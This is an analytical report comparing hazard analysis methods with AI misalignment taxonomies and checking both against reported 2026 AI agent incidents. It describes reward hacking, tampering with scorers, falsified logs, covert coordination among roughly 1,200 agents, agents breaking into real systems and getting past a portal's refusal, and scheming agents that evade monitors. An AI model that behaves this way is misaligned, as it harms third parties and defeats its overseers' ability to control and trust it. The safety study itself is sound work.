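| Carlucci, STPA | The agent puts finishing its task ahead of an order to stop | Specification gaming | Relabelled |
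| Carlucci, STPA | False feedback misleads the staff | Deception as the easier result | Relabelled |
| Carlucci, STPA | The agent acts to avoid the effects of a shutdown | Resource-hungry planner | Relabelled |
| Carlucci, FRAM | Several safeguards weaken together | None | New |
| Carlucci, FRAM | Safeguards don't suit a new model | Sharp left turn | Refined: monitors need a fresh test before each upgrade |
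| Carlucci, FRAM | The agent's work becomes the standard for judging it | Sycophancy and bias | Refined: some tests must come from a source independent of the agent |
| Carlucci, FRAM | The agent's explanation steers the reviewer | Playing the training game, where the model learns to sound persuasive | Refined: reviewers must find faults without relying on the explanation |
| Mylius, STPA | Business pressure delays a shutdown | Production web; Cotra's racing company | Refined: somebody must have authority to insist |
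| Mylius, STPA | The agent retains information that a reset should have removed | Playing the training game | Refined: resets need verification |
| Mylius, STPA | The agent persuades its auditor | Playing the training game | Refined: auditors need testing under persuasion, and a second opinion |

Three findings are new, seven are refined and three are relabelled. In the table by Barrett and colleagues, nine of the sixteen scenarios are relabelled and only four are refined. Starting from the organisation seems to produce more useful detail about known dangers, but hardly any more dangers that were not already listed.

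The tally probably overstates the two studies' contribution. It covers the findings they highlight and only a few of Carlucci and colleagues' 35 scenario types, many of which are everyday technical faults such as a broken connection. The delayed shutdown is also a borderline case, because Critch had already described competition overriding people's judgement. Mylius adds the security team's lack of authority.

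A wider baseline would change at least one verdict. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which appeared two months before Carlucci and colleagues' study, already describes organisational drift, in which staff hand more and more safety work to AI and gradually lose the understanding they would need to intervene. The review rates this as highly plausible where strong oversight is lacking. Barrett and colleagues had also described people relaxing safeguards after a quiet period. Compared with this earlier work, correlated drift counts as refined. The useful addition is that one set of policy decisions can weaken several safeguards at once, so an author shouldn't treat those safeguards as independent.

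### What the studies left out

A safety-case author who replaced the taxonomies with these two studies would lose seven of the thirteen baseline routes, which have no real counterpart in either study.

Three of the seven happen in society at large: the production web, getting what you measure, and gradual disempowerment. Both studies put the system boundary around the developer. Carlucci and colleagues explain that they left out harm to society as a whole because it is a loss for a different stakeholder, and mixing the two levels would have blurred the analysis. The narrower boundary is a sensible way to get an analysis finished, but it excludes some of the largest losses described in the alignment literature.

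The other four cases could occur inside an AI company: the influence-seeking cascade, the sincere false belief, paternalism, and the misaligned AI with a human accomplice. Mylius's persuaded auditor resembles the accomplice but does not want to help with a theft.

The remaining six routes appear only in part, usually as behaviour without an explanation. For example, Mylius assumes that the agent may be deceptive, whereas Hubinger tried to explain why training might produce a deceptive model. Reward tampering partly matches Carlucci and colleagues' hazard that a system may influence the tests or training data used to evaluate it. Mylius considered only the period after deployment, and Carlucci and colleagues treated the use of a model as the process to control. An analyst could draw training as a control loop, with the reward as a command and test results as feedback. Neither study did this,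 so an author who relied on them would know many ways oversight can fail but very little about which models are likely to need it.

FRAM is also restricted by its assumption that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues say that an agent deliberately adapting its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. The difference could be large. If safeguards are weak on one day in 20, an honest mistake has a 5 per cent chance of falling on a weak day, but an agent that could tell which days were weak might act only on those days. An author can use the FRAM patterns to explain how weak days come about, but not to estimate how much a scheming agent would gain from them.

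*Engineering a safer world*, an essay named after a book by Leveson, addresses the same problem. Its writer, who modelled loss-of-control risk at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024, admires Leveson's approach but thinks AI differs from most technology because it can act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. An AI might influence politicians and regulators as well as the engineers who supervise it. Even honest automation of research could weaken oversight, because a company with fewer human researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers. STPA's diagrams can show this kind of influence, but only if the analyst thinks to draw the arrows for it.

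### Do organisational faults count as routes?

All three new findings concern the organisation, and a critic could say that they aren't routes to misalignment. A missing name on an organisation chart doesn't give a model bad goals. A slow shutdown would be just as dangerous if a hacker had taken over the agent, and any competent security manager would want to fix it. On this view, the studies have rediscovered good management and labelled it AI safety. Carlucci and colleagues evidently take this objection seriously, since they discarded one pattern because of it.

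The reply is that misaligned behaviour needs an opportunity before it can do harm. Two of the three conditions for harm in the hospital's fault tree, a silent alarm and a late response by staff, concerned the safeguards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on disasters in other fields to argue more generally that AI developers must manage their social, organisational and cultural processes as well as their technology, partly because incentives shift effort from safety to new features. This supports studying organisations, but it doesn't confirm any particular finding about AI companies.

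Which side is right depends on what the safety case claims. The one Mylius started from is the kind that claims even a misaligned model couldn't cause a catastrophe in a given setting, and drift and slow decisions are among the main things that could make that claim false. If a safety case instead claims that the model has no misaligned goals, drift and slow decisions are irrelevant, and its author needs the taxonomies.

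The organisational findings describe the later part of a route to harm, while most taxonomy entries are strongest on the earlier part. An author can connect the two, for example by asking whether a model that has learned to please its evaluators could also satisfy an overworked reviewer.

However, the critic is right about some of the findings. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report most incidents. If nobody is responsible for sending the report, the company may break the law and others may learn from the incident too late, but the omission can't have caused the incident.

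Neither study had a control group using an informal method, so neither can show that the formal steps produced the findings. Carlucci and colleagues say that analysing the model alone would not have produced their results. That is surely true, since no test of a model could reveal who has the authority to pause it. But an alignment researcher or a security manager who spent as long on the same public documents might have noticed the missing authority too.

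The studies aren't fully independent of each other either. Fillingham also worked on Barrett and colleagues' table, and Carlucci and colleagues thank Mylius for his comments. A fair test would give two similar teams the same documents and the same amount of time, teach the method to only one of them, and have judges compare the lists without knowing which team wrote which. Mylius proposes a pilot in which a developer would compare STPA's findings with those of its current methods, which would be a step toward such a test.

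## Experiments comparing hazard analysis methods in other industries

Researchers in transport, medicine and nuclear power have directly compared hazard analysis methods, which the studies of AI developers did not do. Their results bear on whether people find more hazards with one method than with another, whether they find different hazards, and whether two teams using the same method agree. The last question affects the other two because, if teams using the same method disagree, an apparent difference between methods may only be a difference between people.

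Few studies compare hazard analysis methods, even in fields that use them often. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025), 48 used FMEA and only 12 used two methods.

### Finding more hazards

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the device that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each task, the group had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to list safety requirements for the system's software. Because the groups rotated, a strong group or an easy system couldn't favour just one method.

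| Method | Mean share of all requirements listed | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The students listed about 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but because they also took longer, the difference per hour of work was about 10 per cent. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time, but a busy organisation may not have it. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the other eleven.

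Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of the real hazards that an analysis finds. But the three shares add up to 100 per cent, and they would have added up to more if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. The measure therefore seems to compare the lengths of the lists, and a group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two.

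The second measure is better because it counts types of requirement, such as those about missing feedback or wrong output, so splitting one requirement into several of the same type doesn't raise the count. However, the researchers took the types partly from a classification of control flaws by Leveson, who developed STPA, and STPA directs analysts to look for those flaws. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since the groups wrote only three joint lists with each method.

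Neither researcher invented STPA, but they had some connection to it. One participant in their pilot study was developing software for STPA, and another Stuttgart paper, *An industrial case study on the evaluation of a safety engineering approach*, describes an approach based on STPA.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found almost the same number of hazards with each method. They studied a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher, with about five years' experience, had already analysed it using STPA and listed 22 hazards. A second, with 20 years in industry, used FMEA without looking at the earlier results and listed 21. They roughly estimated that the two analyses took about the same time. Because only one analyst used each method, we can't tell whether STPA made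 up for less experience or the methods are about equally productive.

Sulaman and colleagues developed neither STPA nor FMEA. They point out that the earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA were made by people who had presented STPA or helped to develop it. One of those comparisons concerned a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans. The analysts using STPA identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents.

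STPA therefore did best when its developers ran the comparison, and it no longer produced more hazards than the older method when outsiders ran it. The comparisons differ in too many other ways to establish a pattern. But in the outsiders' study, eight of the 21 hazards from the FMEA had no match in the STPA list. This contradicts the STPA handbook's claim that analysts using STPA found everything the older methods did in every comparison.

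### Finding different hazards

The two lists for the braking system were almost equally long, but half of the STPA hazards were missing from the FMEA. Three of the missing hazards involved the car braking unnecessarily, and all three came from STPA's prompt about commands given too early. The FMEA analyst mostly considered components that fail to do their job, and recorded hazards such as brakes that don't activate. But only the FMEA included a failed switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors.

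Sulaman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Stålhane and Sindre that compared FMEA with misuse cases, which are descriptions of how somebody could use a system wrongly. Misuse cases worked better for problems between the user and the system, while FMEA worked better for problems inside the system. We would expect this if a method mainly helps people see hazards where it directs their attention.

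*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) found even less overlap. Two groups looked for hazards in a London health service in which pharmacists monitor patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a form of brainstorming with prompts such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" The other used a version of FMEA adapted for health care. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

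The SWIFT group listed 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group listed 72 in about five and a half hours. More than half of the risks on each list had no match on the other, even a partial one. The FMEA group marked 12 risks as especially serious and worth pursuing. None of these fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven, including staff recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

Potts and colleagues didn't include a group with no method, and neither did the researchers in Stuttgart or those who studied the braking system. Of the methods they tested, SWIFT is the closest to informal brainstorming. Its users listed risks more than twice as fast as the FMEA group, although the FMEA group also had to score each risk and decide what to do about it. Four of the five FMEA participants said the workshop had changed how they understood the risks in their work, compared with one of the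 five in the SWIFT group. FMEA may well have been worth the extra hours, but it didn't make SWIFT redundant.

Potts and colleagues also compared the workshops' findings with the service's existing incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board minutes. The investigations and interviews identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but neither workshop discussed it much. The participants worked from a diagram that covered only tasks the service controlled, so they had little reason to consider what happened between organisations. Neither group mentioned needle safety, or the danger that a patient's paper record might not match the electronic one. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the method's structure.

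The service's own records played a similar role to the informal taxonomies of AI misalignment. They were unsystematic, and both workshops identified many risks missing from them. But relying on either workshop instead of the records would have meant missing one of the service's best-known problems.

Some researchers conclude that analysts should combine methods. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021) compares two teams' independent analyses of a concept for an autonomous ship. One team used an extended form of STPA, and the other used a method that traces uncontrolled flows of information and energy. The researchers then proposed combining the strengths of both methods.

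### Two teams with one method

In 2009 two teams from hospitals in the same English health trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the process in much the same way, with five main steps from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams also scored the failures very differently, so they would have recommended different priorities.

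| Comparison | Methods | Items with a match on the other list |
|---|---|---|
| Two hospital teams | FMEA and FMEA | 17 of 50 and 17 of 50 (34% each) |
| Potts and colleagues | SWIFT and FMEA | 22.5 of 61 (37%) and 23 of 72 (32%), counting partial matches as half |
| Sulaman and colleagues | STPA and FMEA | 11 of 22 (50%) and 13 of 21 (62%) |

Two teams using the same method agreed about as little as the two groups at the warfarin service, who used different methods. The researchers studied different systems and used different rules for counting matches, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the results show that much of the difference between the SWIFT and FMEA lists could have come from the participants.

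The second hospital team used exactly the same method as the first and still found 33 failures that the first had missed. Any competent second analysis adds something, which weakens a common argument for formal methods: that STPA deserves the credit when it finds hazards missing from an earlier analysis.

The same caution applies to the six new findings from the formal analyses of AI, since a second informal review with a few new reviewers might have found just as many.

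Thomas claims that his more formal procedure for writing STPA scenarios improves "repeatability", which was weak in the hospital teams' analyses. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same control structure, teaching only some of them the procedure, and counting how many scenarios each pair of teams shares. They should also have some teams draw their own control structures, since the hospital teams disagreed about failures even though they had described the process similarly.

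Judging whether two items match is also difficult. When two of the researchers at the warfarin service first compared the lists independently, their agreement scored 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then added a category for partial matches and settled their disagreements by discussion. Sorting AI findings into relabelled, refined and new requires similar judgements, so two careful readers would probably disagree about a fair number of them.

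### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards neither team found. Ecologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch some fish from a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

For hazards, suppose one team finds *n*₁, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. The first team found a fraction *m*/*n*₂ of the second team's hazards. If it found the same fraction of all *N* hazards, then *n*₁/*N* = *m*/*n*₂, and so

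*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

At the warfarin service, *n*₁ is 61, *n*₂ is 72 and *m* is about 23, which gives

*N* ≈ 61 × 72 / 23 ≈ 191.

Potts and colleagues report an estimated total of 190 risks, using a version of the formula corrected for small samples. One workshop found about 61 risks and the other about 72, with about 23 in common, so together they found about 110 different risks. On that estimate, they missed about 80, and either group alone would have found fewer than two fifths of the total.

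The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. If only full matches count, *m* falls to 16 and the estimate rises to about 275. If every partial match counts as a full match, *m* is 30 and the estimate falls to about 146.

Analysts also divide hazards differently. For the braking system, 11 items from the STPA correspond to 13 from the FMEA, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards. The formula gives 42 hazards in total with *m* = 11 and about 36 with *m* = 13. The analysts had found 30, so either 12 or about six are still missing, depending on which list's divisions are used. Researchers should rewrite both lists at the same level of detail before using the formula.

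A more serious problem is that some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 50 obvious and 50 obscure. Each team finds 80 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones, or 45 in all. On average, the number they share is

*m* = 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 32.5,

and the formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5 ≈ 62 hazards. The teams have found between 57 and 58 different ones, so they would believe that their combined list was about 92 per cent complete. In fact, they would have missed more than 40 of the 100.

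The estimate is also too low if there were hazards that neither team could have found. For example, if the diagram stops at the warfarin service's own tasks, a message lost between the service and a family doctor adds nothing to *n*₁, *n*₂ or *m*. The figure of 190 is therefore at best an estimate of the risks that people could have found from that diagram.

A small overlap is more informative to a safety-case author than a large one. If two independent teams agree on only a third of their items, and differences in wording don't explain it, then neither team can claim that its list is nearly complete. A large overlap is much weaker evidence of completeness, because the teams may have found the same obvious hazards and missed the same obscure ones. The formula isn't suitable for comparing the existing AI hazard analyses with the alignment taxonomies, because the analysts had read much of the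 alignment literature before they started, so the analyses and taxonomies would overlap even if both were far from complete.

### Checking the lists against real incidents

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing a list with what actually went wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) did this for the two hospital teams, using three years of incident reports. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 (59 per cent) of the 22 reported incidents that involved the two antibiotics and fell within the scope of the analysis. In seven of the other nine, a patient had missed a dose. Neither team had listed missed doses, although they were the most commonly reported problem and presumably easy to imagine.

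Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 health professionals who hadn't taken part to review the results. Only three replied, but one of them noticed that the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies. The teams' likelihood scores were no more reliable. They expected one failure to happen every three or four days, whereas staff who reported that kind of incident rated it as rare. Staff don't report every failure, so the incident reports aren't a perfect standard either.

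These researchers had no method of their own to promote, but they were already sceptical of FMEA. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (2012), the same three questioned the method's evidence more generally.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the US electricity industry, sponsored a comparison of FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and a fifth method for digital control systems in nuclear plants. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides about STPA, describes the institute's work on an emergency cooling system as a "blind study" of which methods could identify "the accident". This design is good because analysts can't improve their result by dividing hazards into smaller pieces. However, one accident gives each method only one pass or fail, and a method might pass because its analyst happened to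 know that kind of equipment.

The institute, which had not invented STPA, concluded from its research that no single method could deal with the complexities of digital hazards. This conclusion is more modest than the claim in the STPA handbook. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories then developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

### Language models as a second team

A language model could provide a cheap second analysis. The 2025 test of a language model on STPA checked the quality of its output, whereas the hospital incident reports showed what the teams had left out. Researchers could also check a model for omissions by giving it a description of how the hospitals use the two antibiotics and seeing whether it lists missed doses. They would need to use unpublished cases for most of their tests, because a model may have been trained on the published analyses and accident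 reports.

Running the same model twice wouldn't produce two independent lists. Suppose each run produces 50 hazards and 45 appear on both lists. The overlap formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 45 ≈ 56 hazards, of which the model has found 55. The combined list would look almost complete, but the two runs share the same training and would tend to omit the same hazards. Two different models might have a similar problem if they learned from similar text.

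A model and a group of employees would make a better pair. The model has probably been trained on more text about deceptive alignment than the employees have read, but the employees know who can reset a password at the weekend. Whoever writes a safety case should get a list of hazards from each before showing either the other's, because otherwise the employees may only edit the model's list.

### What carries over to misaligned AI

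The findings about how analysts work probably carry over best to AI. Two teams may produce very different lists even if they use the same method, and a diagram that leaves something out can mislead both of them. Neither problem depends on whether the system is a train door or an AI agent. AI companies are new and change quickly, so their analysts may well disagree more than hospital staff who have used the same antibiotics for years.

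It is much less clear that STPA's lead over FMEA in Stuttgart would carry over to AI models. The students had design documents that explained what each part of the system did. An analyst can ask how a brake sensor might fail, but can't point to the part of a neural network that contains its goals. This makes an FMEA of the model itself difficult, and STPA isn't much easier if nobody knows what the model believes. The comparisons are more relevant to the company responsible for the model.

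Another difference is that hospitals have records of past incidents. Shebl and colleagues could discover that the teams had left out missed doses because patients had already missed them. No comparable records exist for catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so an analyst could omit the most serious routes to harm and no past case would reveal the mistake. Smaller AI incidents can help only where they have the same causes as the catastrophes.

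The biggest difference between a deceptively aligned agent and brakes or antibiotics is that the agent could look for a way to cause harm that nobody had guarded against. In this respect it would resemble an attacker more than a faulty sensor. In the FMEA of the braking system, an attacker who impersonates a measuring device received the top score for severity but the lowest for probability. Its overall score of 15 was the lowest of all 21 hazards, while the highest was 80. Sulaman and colleagues warn that this score can be misleading.

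An incomplete list of hazards is less useful against a scheming agent than against accidents. Suppose a system has ten equally likely routes to harm and its engineers block nine of them. This prevents about 90 per cent of the harm if the failures are accidental, but it may only delay an agent that is trying to cause harm and can find the tenth route. A method that helps people find a few more routes is therefore very useful against accidents, but against a scheming agent engineers also need safeguards that work whichever route it takes.

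## Testing both kinds of list against the AI incidents of 2026

Incident reports showed that two hospital teams had left missed doses off their lists of failures. AI agents caused several security breaches in 2026, and the companies responsible published enough detail to check lists of routes to misalignment in a similar way.

### What counts as a match

A text counts here only if it was published before the harm it supposedly anticipated and names the specific cause. Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard that safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities. That fits almost any breach, so it doesn't count. In one of their much more specific loss scenarios, staff see accurately what an agent is doing, but their idea of a threat doesn't include that kind of harm. That would count if a company reported the same thing. A match is partial if the text names the right kind of cause but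 puts it in a different part of the system or gives a different reason for it.

The thirteen baseline routes, Mylius's study and the sixteen scenarios from Barrett and colleagues all date from 2025 or earlier. Carlucci and colleagues' study dates from June 2026, so it can be tested against an intrusion in July but not against breaches that began in April. It is safer to leave it out for a breach on 18 June, which it may not predate.

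This rule excludes at least one impressive entry, the row by Pan and colleagues on agents that reach real systems during a test, which closely matches what Anthropic disclosed in July. Their paper also dates from 2026, and unless it came out before the breaches, the row may be a description of those breaches.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them without its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents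 got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend, and found that training had encouraged it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This is specification gaming, and there is better evidence of its cause than for most examples.

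OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, however, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already discovered how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

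This closely resembles Cohen's account in the baseline, where an agent experiments to find out whether its reward depends on a room's temperature or on the thermometer. OpenAI's agents tried to find out what their scorer measured and how they could tamper with it. They also tried to falsify their own records, and METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Cohen's agent goes on to stop people from interfering, but OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders.

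Neither kind of list covered how the agents worked together. OpenAI had intended to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which an agent that cares only about its own score wouldn't obviously do. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, where working together was useful.

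That explanation sounds like goal misgeneralisation, but none of the thirteen routes describes agents with separate tasks finding each other and dividing up the work. Barrett and colleagues left out interactions between AI systems, and Carlucci and colleagues' control structure contains only one agent. Carlucci and colleagues' background description of an AI company says, based on a report by Anthropic, that developers recognise the risk of models discovering unmonitored channels of communication. However, none of their 35 types of loss scenario involves agents secretly cooperating.

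The test itself also contributed to the incident. Many of the supposedly isolated agents used the same credentials for the same internal service. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them were probably impossible. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. A persistent agent given a task with no legitimate solution can score only by cheating, and none of the lists includes this combination.

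OpenAI was already using AI models to check other models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but mainly for coding agents rather than research runs. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Carlucci and colleagues had described monitors that lag behind a new model. This is only a partial match, because the research runs lacked monitors rather than having outdated ones.

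### Two weeks' warning

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of the shared service |
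| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after rebuilding the service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | The breach of Hugging Face's production systems begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents with the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. Responders had found the message board 14 days before the breach. Finding the board an hour sooner would have made little difference, because the staff who knew about it decided to let the test continue.

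That decision matches the scenario in which staff observe an agent correctly but don't recognise the threat. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know how significant the message board was. This fits another scenario, in which a warning is lost before it reaches the person who needs it.

The STPA also produced a rule that would have applied on 7 July. Carlucci and colleagues say that if a model's abilities have exceeded its safeguards and it has caused losses, the company must stop it and not restart it until the safeguards have passed a check against the abilities the model has shown. OpenAI closed the paths it knew about and restarted the tests two days after finding the compromise, and the agents then found another path. A safety-case author who had adopted the rule would at least have had to explain why two days were enough for that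 check.

OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. Carlucci and colleagues had noticed that public documents don't name anyone with that authority. The plan suggests that the authority needed clarifying, but doesn't establish that confusion about it caused the decision on 27 June.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Each test asked the model to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding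 between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. In the third test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

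A false belief explains much, but not all, of this behaviour. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but didn't stop. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal.

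Despite its name, the baseline's "sincere false belief" route doesn't match Claude's case. In that route, the false belief comes from developers penalising only the wrongdoing they catch, whereas Claude's came from a false statement in the prompt. Shah and colleagues' separate category of "mistakes", for harm an AI doesn't know it will cause, is a partial match.

The misunderstanding with Irregular partly resembles the unverified memory reset in Mylius's study. In both cases staff relied on a safeguard nobody had checked, but Mylius was writing about a software bug inside one company. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the developer, so a testing partner wouldn't have appeared in their diagram even if their study had come out in time.

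The earliest breach was in April, and Anthropic identified it on 24 July, at least 85 days later. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic says live monitoring of the test logs would have helped. Mylius also describes company checks that don't look for a particular kind of misbehaviour, although his example is an agent secretly keeping information between tasks.

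### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal denied it some information. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

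OpenAI found the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It gave notice by emailing a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays in Canberra too, based on officials' emails and texts.

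OpenAI has said only that its models took actions it didn't intend, so the cause in training remains unclear. Specification gaming is plausible, because an agent rewarded for finding answers might learn to ignore a refusal. Barrett and colleagues' scenario of an AI that pursues only some of its intended goals fits about equally well. Both count as partial matches until somebody examines the training.

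The late notice came months after Carlucci and colleagues' study, so the study can be tested against it. Their finding that public documents name nobody responsible for reporting incidents doesn't match, since somebody at OpenAI did report this one. Their scenario of a slow decision procedure is closer, but it concerns decisions such as stopping an agent. The late notice left the government unable to investigate or to protect the portal, though it couldn't have caused the breach, which had already happened. The minister responsible has since asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

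A reported Google case has too little detail to include. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, says Google's Gemini broke into three real companies' systems during a cyber test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach was in April.

### How the two kinds of list compare

The table uses the stricter rule about dates.

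| Kind of cause | What happened | Informal baseline | Formal analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | OpenAI's agents cheated and tried to fool their scorer | Match: reward tampering | Match: training rewards the wrong thing (Barrett) |
| Behaviour | Agents with separate tasks joined forces | None | None |
| Behaviour | Claude took real systems for part of a simulation | Partial: "mistakes" (Shah and colleagues) | None |
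| Behaviour | An agent got around Medicare's refusal | Partial: specification gaming | Partial: the AI pursues only some intended goals (Barrett) |
| Set-up | Agents shared a service, and many tasks had no known solution | None | None |
| Set-up | OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning didn't cover the research runs | None | Partial: monitors lag behind a new model (Carlucci) |
| Set-up | Anthropic and its partner left internet access open | None | Partial: nobody verifies a reset (Mylius) |
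| Set-up | A test agent could reach an old government portal | None | None |
| Delay | OpenAI's staff saw the activity but let the test continue | None | Match: staff don't recognise the threat (Carlucci) |
| Delay | OpenAI's leaders didn't know how significant the message board was | None | Match: a warning gets lost (Carlucci) |
| Delay | Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the breaches | None | Partial: checks don't look for the problem (Mylius) |
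| Delay | OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia | None | Partial: a slow decision procedure (Carlucci) |

One would expect taxonomies to account better for behaviour, and formal analyses for the set-up and the delays. The results support this most clearly for delays, where the formal analyses have two matches and two partial matches and the baseline has none. The baseline's lack of matches was predictable, because the DeepMind reviewers had excluded catastrophes caused by people's poor decisions. On behaviour, the baseline is only slightly ahead. The formal analyses have one full match there, a cause that Barrett and colleagues had taken from the alignment literature.

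The formal analyses did worse on set-up than their focus on organisations would suggest, with two partial matches and no full ones. All the incidents happened during tests, but neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Mylius drew a model under test as a process that the company had to control. They also left the testing partner, the other agents and the outside websites out of their diagrams. A safety-case author using STPA could add these now, having learned from the incidents, but that would not count as a success for the earlier analyses.

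The small lead on behaviour depends on the rule about dates. Carlucci and colleagues couldn't have learned about the April breaches from Anthropic, which didn't know about them either. If a text only has to predate the public disclosure, their study counts for every incident. It includes an agent that takes its task to be broader than people intended, which fits the Anthropic cases, and a process that works around a restriction, which fits the Medicare case. The formal analyses would then have three full matches on behaviour, against one for the baseline. This is partly because Carlucci and colleagues treated the agent as a controller with its own beliefs about the task, so STPA's usual questions about false beliefs applied to the AI as well as to the staff.

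However, they didn't derive everything from the method. They had also read Anthropic's reports of earlier models getting around restrictions, which may have suggested some of the scenarios.

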